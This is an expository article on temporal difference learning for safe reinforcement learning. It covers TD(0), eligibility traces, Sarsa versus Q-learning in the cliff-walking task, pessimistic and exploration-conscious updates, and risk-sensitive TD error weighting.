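# Temporal difference learning in safe reinforcement learning: estimating long-term reward while avoiding dangerous states

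## How temporal difference learning estimates long-term reward

Temporal difference (TD) learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. A TD method predicts how much reward lies ahead and improves each prediction by comparing it with the next one. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already did this when it corrected its score for a board position using its score for the position that came after. Sutton (1988) named the idea and gave the first proofs about it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. In his opening example, a forecaster predicts on each day of the week whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises the forecast for days that look like Monday as soon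 as Tuesday's forecast is made, while a conventional method waits until Saturday to adjust its forecasts.

In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also avoid failure states, such as a fall or a collision, while it collects reward. This is difficult because the harm often comes many steps after the choice that caused it. If a robot falls off a ledge, the learning method has to carry the penalty back to the earlier mistake that led to the fall, and TD learning is one way to do this.

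### States, returns and values

The agent is the program that acts and learns. At each time step it is in a state, which describes its situation, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Some tasks come in episodes with a definite end, such as trips through a maze, and others run indefinitely.

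A single reward says little about whether an action was wise, so the agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from the present moment onward. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every further step of delay:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + …

When the discount factor γ is below 1, the discounted sum of rewards stays finite even if the task never ends. γ also determines how much a distant danger affects the return. A penalty of -100 weighted by γ¹⁰⁰ contributes about -37 to the return when γ is 0.99, but about -0.003 when γ is 0.9. An agent with the smaller discount factor therefore has almost no reason to turn around until the danger is close, when it may be too late.

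The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows a given policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both values depend on the policy. For example, a square two steps from a pit is harmless if the policy is to turn left there but fatal if it is to walk straight on.

Values at neighbouring moments fit together, because the return does. The return now is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step, G_t = R_{t+1} + γ G_{t+1}. Taking the expectation of both sides gives the Bellman equation:

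V(s) = E[ R_{t+1} + γ V(S_{t+1}) | S_t = s ]

The value of a state is the reward the agent expects on leaving it plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Suppose that one in ten crossings from a ledge ends in a fall with a value of -100, and the other nine reach ground with a value of 20. Without discounting, the ledge has a value of 0.1 × (-100) + 0.9 × 20 = 8. This value is positive even though the fall is terrible and fairly likely, because an expected return averages good and bad outcomes.

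### From the Bellman equation to the TD(0) update

An agent with a complete model of its environment, including the probability of every next state and reward, can compute values by planning alone. Dynamic programming does this by sweeping over the states, setting each value to the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeating until the values stop changing. Most robots can't use this method because nobody has a complete model of their environments.

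Monte Carlo methods need no model. The agent runs an episode to its end, adds up the rewards that followed each state, and moves that state's estimate toward the total. The drawback is that the agent cannot update its estimates until the episode ends.

TD learning takes something from each approach. Since the agent cannot compute the expectation in the Bellman equation, it uses the single transition that it has just experienced, as Monte Carlo methods use single episodes. Since it does not have the true value of the next state either, it uses its current estimate, as dynamic programming does. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* puts the comparison neatly: the Monte Carlo target is uncertain because it is a sample, the dynamic programming target because it contains an estimate, and the TD target for both reasons. The simplest version, TD(0), makes this change after every step:

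V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s′ is the next state and r is the reward received in moving to it. The sum r + γV(s′) is the TD target. The target minus the current estimate is the TD error, often written δ. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error the agent corrects in each update. States that end an episode have value 0 by definition. Suppose a state's estimate is 10, the reward is -1, the next state's estimate is 4 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 2.6 and the TD error is -7.4, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 9.26.

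Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the agent can compute the TD target at every time step, whereas a Monte Carlo target needs the entire episode. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home but, after 25 minutes, is stuck in a traffic jam with another 25 to go. A TD learner raises the original estimate toward 50 minutes immediately, without waiting for the drive to end as a Monte Carlo learner would.

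Temporal difference learning updates its estimates using other estimates. With a table that holds one entry per state, the estimates still converge to the true values under proper conditions, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The policy must stay fixed, the agent must keep returning to every state, and either γ must be below 1 or every episode must be certain to end. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the agent can overcome any bad starting estimate, and fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that noise dies out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets both requirements. A constant step size does not. If it is small enough, the estimates are right on average, but in a random environment they keep fluctuating with the latest outcomes. None of these conditions limits how often the agent enters dangerous states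 while learning, and the requirement to keep returning to every state means that it must continue to visit them.

The prediction methods above assume a fixed policy. To improve its behaviour, the agent switches to the actions with the highest estimated values, estimates the values of the new policy, and repeats. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this cycle for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, apply it to action values and differ in which policy the learned values describe.

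### A corridor that ends in a pit

An agent follows a policy of walking down a corridor, one square at a time, into a pit. Falling in gives a reward of -100 and ends the episode; every other reward is 0. There is no discounting, the step size is 0.5, and all value estimates start at 0. The true value of every square under this policy is -100, because every walk ends in the pit.

On the first walk, each move before the fall goes from a square worth 0 to another worth 0 with no reward, so the TD error is 0 and the estimates don't change. When the agent falls from the last square, the target is -100 and the estimate is 0, so the estimate moves halfway, to -50. On the second walk, the agent steps from the second-to-last square onto the last one, which is now worth -50, so the estimate for the second-to-last square drops to -25. The fall then lowers the estimate for the last square from -50 to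 -75. The table shows the estimates after each of the first four falls.

| Falls so far | Next to the pit | 2nd from the pit | 3rd from the pit | 4th from the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | -75 | -25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | -87.5 | -50 | -12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | -93.75 | -68.75 | -31.25 | -6.25 |

Each fall spreads the negative value back one more square. In a corridor of ten squares, the starting square's value stays at exactly 0 for the first nine falls. It drops to about -0.1 on the tenth and reaches -50, half its true value of -100, after nineteen.

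An agent free to change its policy would not need to wait so long, because it could turn back at the last square as soon as that square's estimated value fell below those of the alternatives. But this only helps if the agent can still turn back there. With a car at speed or a robot already off balance, the danger has to show in the estimates for much earlier states, from which recovery is still possible, and one-step TD lowers those estimates last. Because the table started at 0, every estimate is also too high until it converges.

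### Carrying the warning back faster

One remedy is to look further ahead before bootstrapping. An n-step method adds up n actual rewards and only then falls back on an estimate:

R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + … + γⁿ⁻¹ R_{t+n} + γⁿ V(S_{t+n})

The n-step target is the TD(0) target when n = 1 and the Monte Carlo return when n is longer than the episode. In the corridor, a three-step method would set the estimated values of the three squares nearest the pit to -50 after a single fall. The agent has to wait n steps before making each update, because the target includes the rewards from those steps.

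TD(λ), which Sutton introduced in the 1988 paper, gets a similar effect without choosing one n. Each state carries a number called its eligibility trace. The trace goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and shrinks by the factor γλ on every step after that, where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. Whenever a TD error δ occurs, the agent corrects every state in proportion to its trace e(s):

V(s) ← V(s) + α δ e(s)

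A state visited long ago has a faint trace and receives a small correction. This works because, as long as the estimates do not change during the episode, the full Monte Carlo error, G_t − V(S_t), equals the sum of all TD errors from time t onward, each discounted by its distance from t. TD(λ) passes these errors back to earlier states but shrinks them by an additional factor of λ per step. When λ = 0, it updates only the current state's estimate, and when λ = 1, it applies only the ordinary discount and reproduces learning from final outcomes. Sutton proved the λ = 1 equivalence for linear predictors and noted that the step-by-step version often needs only 1/M of the memory for sequences of up to M steps, because it does not store every past prediction.

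After one fall in the corridor, the choice of method makes this difference:

| Method | Next to the pit | 2nd from the pit | 3rd from the pit | 4th from the pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | -50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-step TD | -50 | -50 | -50 | 0 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.5 | -50 | -25 | -12.5 | -6.25 |
| TD(λ), λ = 1 | -50 | -50 | -50 | -50 |

Setting λ = 1 looks best for safety in the corridor because every walk there ends the same way. In a variant where the last square is slippery, one crossing in ten ends in the pit and the rest end safely with a reward of 0. Every square is then worth -10, but the return from each walk is either 0 or -100, with a standard deviation of 30. If the first walk ends in a fall, λ = 1 sets the estimate for every square to -50, five times the true value, and a run of safe walks then moves the estimates most of the way back to 0.

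With a one-step method, that noise directly affects only the last square's estimate. The square before it learns from this estimate, which already averages over many crossings and, with a step size of 0.1, eventually fluctuates by about 7 points around -10. The gap in noise between the two methods tends to widen in longer tasks, because a full return adds up the randomness of every reward and transition along the way. The one-step target has low variance because it depends on only one random reward and one random transition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this target is biased, however, because the next state's estimate may be wrong. In the corridor, most estimates were wrong through the first nine falls. The bias shrinks as the estimates improve.

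An example in Sutton's paper shows why the trade can be worth making. A player has learned from long experience that a certain board position loses 90% of the time. In a new game, the player reaches a position never seen before, moves from it into the bad one, and then happens to win. A method that learns from outcomes rates the new position as a win, because that is the only result that has ever followed it. A TD method rates it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. If the bad position were a dangerous ledge, the first method would have learned from one lucky escape that the path to the ledge is safe.

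Textbooks long treated it as an open question whether TD or Monte Carlo methods learn faster from limited experience, though experiments tended to favor TD. In Sutton's own test, a random walk over five states, TD(0) converged faster than Monte Carlo and with less data, according to the economics survey. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (2023) gives a partial theoretical answer. It proves that as the number of episodes grows, the mean squared error of the TD estimate of a state's value is never larger than that of the Monte Carlo estimate. TD's advantage can be even greater when estimating the difference in value between two states, which is what matters for choosing between them. The Monte Carlo error in that difference grows with the full length of the task, while the TD error grows only with the time until the paths from the two states cross.

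This result concerns the limit of many episodes and assumes that the state description is complete. TD exploits the Markov property, the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) advises that Monte Carlo methods are usually more effective where that assumption fails. If the corridor is sometimes icy and the agent can feel the ice only at the entrance, the full return still connects the icy entrance with the fall. A one-step method updates the entrance's value from the middle squares, which look the same with or without ice, so its estimate averages over both cases. This is an argument for a large λ in safety problems with poor sensors. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) likewise treats the better target as dependent on the problem.

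Designers tend to choose an intermediate value of n, between one-step TD and full returns. In a standard test, a random walk with nineteen states, intermediate values gave the lowest error over the first ten episodes.

### From tables to neural networks

A robot that sees through a camera will hardly meet the same image twice, so a table with one entry per state is useless to it. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or a neural network whose parameters w all states share. The TD error then adjusts the parameters:

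w ← w + α δ ∇V(s; w)

The last term, the gradient, measures how strongly each parameter affects the prediction for state s. The update adjusts each parameter in proportion to that effect and treats the target as a fixed number.

When states share parameters, learning about one state changes the predictions for others. This can greatly improve safety, because one fall from a ledge can lower the value of similar ledges that the agent has never stood on. It can also make the agent less safe, for instance when many safe steps across ordinary floor raise the value of a ledge that resembles floor. The convergence guarantee for tables does not hold in general for function approximation, where TD(0) can diverge.

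The deep Q-network (DQN), a 2015 system for playing Atari games, made standard two techniques that keep such training workable. One is the target network, a second copy of the network used only to compute targets. Without it, changing the network's prediction for a state usually changes its prediction for the next state too, which moves the target. The training program holds the copy fixed and refreshes it from the main network every few thousand updates, or blends in a small fraction of the main network's parameters at every step. Either way, the targets move slowly enough for the main network's predictions to catch up.

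The other device is the replay buffer, which stores past transitions. Each transition consists of a state, the action the agent took there, the reward, and the next state. The agent learns from random batches of these transitions, so it can reuse each one many times and avoid training on long runof consecutive, similar ones. Because the buffer contains actions chosen by older policies, the algorithm must be able to learn from behaviour that differs from its current policy, as Q-learning can.

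With replay, the agent in the corridor needs one fall instead of ten to lower its value estimate for the tenth square. It needed ten because each fall supplied only one pass of updates. If the agent stores the first walk and replays it nine times, it gets exactly the same estimates as it would from nine more falls. Replaying the walk backwards is faster still, because a single pass from the pit to the start lowers the estimate for every square.

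The network learns from a stored transition only when that transition is sampled. If a replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions and only one records a fall, about one random batch of 32 in every 3,000 will include it. Dangerous events are rare in the data of any agent that behaves reasonably well, so uniform sampling gives the network few examples of what a safety designer most needs it to learn.

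### A safe policy and safe learning

Calling a learning agent safe can mean that its final policy rarely or never enters a failure state, or that the agent rarely fails while it is still learning.

In a simulator, usually only the final policy matters. Ten thousand falls by a simulated robot use only some electricity, and each one improves the estimates, so TD learning suits this setting well. Even here, accurate values do not guarantee caution. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, falling into the pit subtracts 100, and a shortcut saves two steps but adds a 1% risk of falling in. The shortcut gains 2 points and loses 1 on average, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. The designer can raise the penalty until the agent avoids the shortcut, but has to guess how large a penalty is enough.

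When a learning agent controls a physical robot or adjusts a patient's medication, its failures during learning cause real harm. Plain TD learning is poorly suited to these settings because the agent learns about a danger, such as a pit, only after falling into it. Experience replay and eligibility traces help the agent learn more from one fall, but it still has to fall once. The customary starting value of 0 makes the problem worse. If every step gives a reward of -1, the estimated values of actions the agent has tried drop below 0 while those of untried actions stay at 0. The agent therefore prefers untried actions, including stepping into the pit. Starting all values at -100 would reverse this preference, but the agent might then settle for the first tolerable routine it finds and never discover a good route that is also safe. To avoid the first fall deliberately, the agent needs information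 from outside its own experience, such as a simulator, a log of someone else's accidents, or a limit that an engineer set in advance.

The two standards can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent falls 500 times during training and never afterwards, while another falls 3 times during training and then once in every thousand runs. The second agent has fewer total falls until it has completed 497,000 runs after training.

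## Which policy the values describe, and why it changes how close the agent goes to danger

A learning agent has to try actions other than the one it currently rates highest, because its estimates may be wrong. The most common method is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability ε (epsilon), the agent picks at random from all available actions. Otherwise it takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. The random pick can also be the greedy action, so each of the other actions has a probability of ε divided by the number of actions (McGill University lecture notes, 2026). With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent takes the greedy action 92.5% of the time and each of the other three 2.5% of the time.

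When an epsilon-greedy agent explores, it is as likely to choose a fatal action as a harmless one. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most exploration methods ignore the risk of actions. An epsilon-greedy agent standing beside a cliff will sometimes step off it, even if it has learned that this is a bad idea. Whether the agent goes near the cliff at all depends on whether its values account for those random steps.

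### Four values for the next state

TD methods for learning action values share one update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ × (value of s′) − Q(s, a) ]

In the next state s′, the agent has an estimate for each action and must turn these into a single number. The methods differ only in how they do this.

Sarsa uses the estimate for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, so its target is:

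r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Since the next action, a′, is sometimes random, the learned values describe the agent's behaviour, including its exploration. Sarsa is therefore on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy that generates the data.

Expected Sarsa averages over all the actions in s′, weighting each by the probability π(a′|s′) that the policy chooses it:

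r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′)

On average, Expected Sarsa changes the estimate by the same amount as Sarsa, but its update doesn't depend on which next action the agent happened to take. Van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues proved in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (2009) that it converges under the same conditions as Sarsa, with less variance in its updates. This helps when the danger is rare. If an agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off a cliff, Sarsa lowers its estimate to account for that risk only when the step comes up, and then lowers it too far. Once the agent has an estimate for the fatal action, Expected Sarsa gives it a weight of 2.5% in every update.

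Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the best action in s′, whatever the agent does there:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The values describe the greedy policy even while the agent follows a different one, which makes Q-learning off-policy. According to the textbook section *On-Policy Learning*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, such a learner can find the optimal policy even if it acts at random, as long as it explores enough. (Taking the maximum also tends to make the estimates too high, because it favours actions that the agent has overestimated.)

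Pessimistic Q-learning mixes the best action with the worst:

r + γ [ (1 − κ) max Q(s′, a′) + κ min Q(s′, a′) ]

Chris Gaskett proposed a method of this kind, β-pessimistic Q-learning, in 2003. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) use the mix above in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* and call their method comparable to Gaskett's. They interpret κ (kappa) as the probability that an adversary takes control of the agent in the next state and picks the action that hurts it most.

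Suppose the agent has just stepped onto a square beside a cliff, for a reward of -1 and with no discounting. Its estimates there are -10 for going forward, -12 for moving away from the edge, -12 for stepping back and -113 for stepping over. These four numbers give quite different targets:

| Method | Value of the next state | TD target |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, if the agent goes forward next | -10 | -11 |
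| Sarsa, if the agent steps over the edge next | -113 | -114 |
| Expected Sarsa, ε = 0.1 | -12.7 | -13.7 |
| Q-learning | -10 | -11 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning, κ = 0.1 | -20.3 | -21.3 |

Expected Sarsa's target is only 2.7 points below Q-learning's here. But each square's value is used to compute the target for the square before it, so the differences add up along the cliff.

### The cliff-walking task

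The standard textbook demonstration is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each step gives a reward of -1, except that stepping into the cliff gives -100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. Rewards are not discounted, and ε stays at 0.1.

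The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal, which takes 13 steps. Q-learning learns this optimal route, while Sarsa learns a longer one through the upper part of the grid, which takes 15 or 17 steps depending on the row. Q-learning still earns less reward while learning. Over 500 episodes with exploration left on, it settles at a total reward of roughly -50 per episode, compared with roughly -25 for Sarsa.

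Falls explain most of the gap. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, one action in four leads over the edge, so a 10% rate of random actions gives a 2.5% chance of a fall per step. The agent survives ten such steps with probability 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%, so it has about a 22% chance of falling. The start square also borders the cliff, which raises the risk to about a quarter per attempt. Since each fall sends the agent back to try again, it falls about once every three episodes and loses about 33 points per episode. The rest of the 50 points comes from the 13 steps of the route, a few random detours and the stretches repeated after falls.

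Q-learning's estimate for the start square converges to -13. This is exactly right for an agent that always takes the greedy action, because Q-learning estimates the values of the greedy policy. The estimate is wrong by nearly 40 points as a forecast of what the exploring agent will collect.

Sarsa's values account for falls. If the agent explores 10% of the time, each step beside the cliff loses it 1 point, plus an average of 2.5 from the risk of falling. Over ten steps, that risk loses it about 25 points. Walking one row higher adds only two steps, and the agent would then need two badly timed random moves to fall, so the higher path is better for this agent.

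All the randomness in the cliff-walking task comes from the agent's own choices, and Expected Sarsa averages it out. In tests by van Seijen and colleagues, Expected Sarsa earned more reward per episode than Sarsa or Q-learning at every step size. With a large step size, Sarsa did worse over 100,000 episodes than over the first 100 because its values diverged.

Q-learning tends to find a wide route around the cliff first, then shorten it as its estimates of the greedy policy improve, until the agent is walking along the edge. Because the agent is still exploring, it can fall more often as it learns.

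### Caution that lasts only as long as exploration

Sarsa keeps its distance from the cliff only because the agent still takes random actions. On the ten steps beside the cliff, the agent loses about 10 × (ε/4) × 100 = 250ε points to falls on average, while on the row above it loses 2 points to extra steps. Ignoring smaller effects, the two losses are equal at ε = 0.008. If a designer lowers ε below that, as is common late in training, a Sarsa agent whose estimates keep up with the change will move to the edge.

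The usual convergence result for Sarsa requires that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often and that its policy become greedy in the limit, for instance with ε = 1/t at time t. Under these conditions, Sarsa reaches the optimal policy, and both methods end up on the same path along the cliff. If ε stays fixed, on-policy improvement stops at the best policy among those that keep exploring at that rate. McGill University's notes give this result for epsilon-soft policies, which always leave every action some minimum probability.

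The edge path is also the best one once exploration stops. Nothing in the grid pushes the agent over, so a greedy agent never falls, and it reaches the goal in 13 steps instead of 15 or 17. Q-learning leaves out only the agent's own random actions, so it still accounts for danger that comes from the environment. If wind blew the agent over the edge on 2.5% of steps whatever it chose to do, Q-learning would also learn to stay away from the cliff.

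Problems arise when the deployed robot is less reliable than the one used in training, for example because its motors slip or its commands arrive late. Sarsa's detour gives some protection against such faults, but by accident, because the designer chose ε for exploring the grid, not to match how often the motors fail.

When Sarsa learns from a replay buffer, its values describe a mix of the agent's past policies, some of which may have explored more than the current one. Q-learning and Expected Sarsa avoid this by recomputing the next state's value from the current estimates, and with Expected Sarsa the designer can choose how much random action that value includes.

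### Setting the pessimism in advance

A designer who wants caution that does not fade can build it into the target. Matthias Heger's Q̂-learning, from 1994, takes this to the limit:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

The estimate can only fall, so it ends at the worst result the environment has ever produced for that action. If driving down a road is safe 999 times in 1,000 and ends in a crash once, the action gets the value of the crash. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested this update in a cliff world with random outcomes and found it extremely pessimistic.

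In the ordinary cliff-walking task, Heger's update would send the agent along the edge. Each action there has only one possible outcome, so the worst case is the same as the average case. The update also assumes that the agent will choose its best action in the next state, so it doesn't guard against the agent's own random steps, only against bad luck in the environment. If its estimates start at 0, it reaches the same values as Q-learning.

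The κ mix guards against the agent losing control of its actions. With κ = 0.1, the values for squares beside the cliff include a 10% chance of going over at every step, four times the real rate under 10% exploration. One row higher, a fall requires two takeovers in a row, which has a 1% chance. Over ten squares, that still adds up to an expected penalty of about 10 points, so the agent does better by taking two more steps to reach the top row. It will keep to this route after ε has fallen to zero, because κ does not depend on exploration. The agent therefore takes four extra steps on every trip, even if no takeover ever happens.

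Klima and colleagues prove that for a fixed κ the estimates converge to the best values obtainable under such takeovers, and that they approach the ordinary optimal values as κ shrinks to zero. The agent has to know or estimate κ, but it never has to experience a takeover, which helps with attacks and failures too rare or too damaging to train on. It still needs to know how bad the worst action is. If it has never stepped off the cliff and its estimate for doing so is still the initial 0, the minimum will be the value of some harmless action, and the pessimism will give the agent little protection.

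Klima and colleagues' general formula lets the alternative controller follow any policy, adversarial or not, and take over with any probability. A uniformly random policy can represent faults. If this random controller takes over with probability ε and the agent is otherwise greedy, the formula gives exactly Expected Sarsa's target for epsilon-greedy exploration. A designer could therefore explore with ε = 0.1 during training but use 0.01 in the target, if faults will affect the finished robot's commands that often. This seems more sensible than accepting whatever safety margin the exploration rate produces.

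*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) uses the same mix of best and worst actions to offset overestimation in Q-learning's target. It argues that low estimates help in highly random regions of low value, because they discourage the agent from exploring there, while high estimates help in random regions of high value. A single fixed κ lowers the estimates in both kinds of region. Risk-sensitive updates instead give more weight to outcomes that are worse than predicted.

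### Finding the best policy for an agent that will explore

Q-learning finds the best policy for an agent that never explores, and the designer then adds exploration to it. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) instead studies optimising a policy with the exploration already included. The goal is to find the policy π that earns the highest expected return when the agent follows π with probability 1 − ε and a fixed exploration policy π₀ with probability ε. If π₀ picks uniformly among the actions, π is the best policy to run with epsilon-greedy exploration.

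They solve the problem by treating exploration as part of the environment. In the modified environment, choosing action a has its normal consequences with probability 1 − ε and the consequences of an exploratory action otherwise:

r_ε(s, a) = (1 − ε) r(s, a) + ε r_π₀(s)

P_ε(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) P(s′|s, a) + ε P_π₀(s′|s)

Here r_π₀ and P_π₀ are the average reward and the next-state probabilities under the exploration policy. The optimal policy in this modified environment is the exploration-conscious policy in the real one, so any standard method can find it.

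Shani and colleagues give two ways to learn it. One uses Expected Sarsa's target with ε held constant. The other, which they call the surrogate approach, records the action the agent chose instead of the one it carried out. If the agent chooses to go forward and a random draw sends it over the edge, the update lowers the value of going forward on that square. To use the surrogate approach in a deep network, the programmer only has to change which action goes into the replay buffer. When the values are stored in a table, Shani and colleagues prove that both approaches converge under the usual step-size conditions, though the surrogate version needs a second set of values and some extra updates.

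Once an agent has the exploration-conscious policy for a given ε, running it with a smaller ε never lowers its expected return from any state. A designer can therefore train at 10% exploration and deploy at 0% without losing expected return. The policy is not necessarily the best one for an agent that doesn't explore. In cliff walking, for example, it still takes the detour. The guarantee covers expected return, not the number of falls. It also applies only to the exact solution, and Shani and colleagues note that an agent whose values have not converged has no such guarantee.

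They also bound how far the exploring agent can fall short of the optimal return:

ε L / (1 − γ) + 2 (1 − ε) γ δ / (1 − γ)

L is the most that the agent can lose by following the exploration policy for one step and acting optimally afterwards, and δ is the largest error in its estimated values. More exploration increases the first term, which is the loss from random actions and detours. It reduces the second, because the agent relies on its faulty estimates less often. Near a cliff, though, the bound is not very informative. With a penalty of 100 for falling and one fatal action in four, L is about 25. At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the first term alone is 250, which is two and a half times the penalty for a fall.

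The guarantee about switching exploration off fails when the agent explores by adding Gaussian noise to a continuous action such as a steering angle, which is common in robotics. Shani and colleagues prove that reducing this noise can make the policy worse. Suppose an agent must drive through a barrier that has two narrow gaps close together. If the noise is large enough, the agent does best to aim at the midpoint between the gaps, because that gives it the highest chance of getting through either one. If the noise is then removed, the agent still aims at the midpoint and hits the barrier every time.

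The noise did no such harm in their experiments. They trained agents on six simulated robot tasks, and the surrogate approach scored higher than the standard algorithm during training on all six. Every policy also scored higher with the noise removed. They then tested five Atari games in which one wrong action can end the episode, with ε at 0.01 during training and 0.001 in the final tests. The surrogate approach raised the test score from 9,049 to 12,846 on Riverraid and from 1,720 to 2,686 on Frostbite, but lowered it slightly on Breakout, from 402 to 392. The version based on Expected Sarsa's target was less impressive and did worse than the standard algorithm on Frostbite. The experiments measured score and did not count failures separately.

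Accounting for exploration has a drawback in their variant of cliff walking. A narrow passage connects the two sides of the grid, and the agent has to explore a lot to find its way through, so they set ε to 0.3. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 1 point for a fall, which ends the episode, and gets a tiny reward on a few squares near the start. With 30% random actions, the passage is so dangerous that the best exploration-conscious policy is to stay on the starting side and never go to the goal. Shani and colleagues then used what they knew about the grid to lower ε to 0.1 in the passage and the two squares around it, keeping 0.3 everywhere else. This improved the exploration-conscious agents but did not help ordinary Q-learning, whose target contains no ε.

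## Changing the update so that bad surprises count more

Suppose an agent can take a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1, or refuse it and get 0. The expected return of the gamble is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-50) = 4, so Sarsa and Q-learning both learn a value near 4 and the agent accepts. They would learn the same value for a sure payment of 4. A rarer disaster can affect the value even less, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points lowers the expected return by only 1.

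Raising the penalty until the agent refuses would again require some guesswork. In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998) proposed a method that leaves the rewards unchanged and changes how strongly the agent reacts to surprises. Later papers usually cite their 2002 version.

### Unequal weights for good and bad surprises

A positive TD error means that things went better than predicted, and a negative one that they went worse. Neuneier and Mihatsch multiply positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ before the usual update:

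Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (1 − κ) δ if δ > 0

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (1 + κ) δ if δ < 0

Here δ is the ordinary Q-learning error, and κ is a parameter between -1 and 1. Setting κ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, positive values make the agent avoid risk, and negative values make it seek risk. This κ is unrelated to the takeover probability in pessimistic Q-learning, which is written with the same letter.

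With κ = 0.5, a win moves the gamble's estimate half as far as usual and a loss moves it one and a half times as far. The estimate Q settles where the two pulls cancel on average:

0.9 × 0.5 × (10 − Q) + 0.1 × 1.5 × (-50 − Q) = 0

This simplifies to -3 − 0.6Q = 0, so Q = -5. The agent now refuses the gamble, because refusing is worth 0.

For a gamble with two outcomes, the rule has the same effect as multiplying the odds of the bad outcome by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) and then taking an ordinary average. At κ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance of losing) become 3 to 9 (a 25% chance).

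| κ | Odds of the loss multiplied by | Chance of losing implied by the value | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 14.3% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25% | -5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 67.9% | -30.7 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 95.7% | -47.4 |

The agent starts to refuse at about κ = 0.29. As κ approaches 1, the value approaches -50, the worst case. At κ = 0.5, the agent treats a 1 in 1,000 disaster as roughly a 3 in 1,000 disaster, and this multiplier is the same whether the agent loses 50 points or 50,000.

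Neuneier and Mihatsch state that for any κ strictly between -1 and 1, the learned values converge with probability one when the agent stores them in a table. The usual conditions on step sizes and exploration apply, and the discount factor must be below 1. Learning slows as κ nears -1 or 1. In the planning version of the update, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − α(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ). With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this guarantees a 5% reduction per sweep at κ = 0 but only 0.5% at κ = 0.9. A larger step size recovers some of the lost speed.

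One test of the method used an artificial stock whose price tends to rise but becomes more likely to crash the higher it gets. As κ increased, the agent bought the stock in fewer situations. At κ = 0.9 it bought in only five, and at κ = 1 it never bought, because the price could always fall. In 10,000 simulated runs from a risky starting point for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the higher settings produced fewer losses, while the distribution of gains hardly changed. A penalty on variance would have discouraged large gains as well as large losses.

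The rule affects the final values only if surprises keep occurring. If every action has one fixed result, all of Q-learning's TD errors shrink to zero as the estimates converge. In the cliff-walking grid, a Q-learning agent with κ = 0.5 therefore still learns to walk along the edge. Sarsa's errors persist because the agent's own random steps cause them, so if the designer applies the same weights to Sarsa, the 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff affects the values as if it were about 7%.

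### Applying a utility function to the TD error

Multiplying by 1 − κ or 1 + κ amounts to passing the TD error through a line with a bend at zero. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, allow many other shapes. Their update passes the error through a utility function u and subtracts a reference level x₀, usually 0:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ u(δ) − x₀ ]

The estimate settles where the average of u(δ) equals x₀. If u is concave, meaning that its slope decreases as δ rises, bad surprises change the estimate more than good ones of the same size, so the agent avoids risk.

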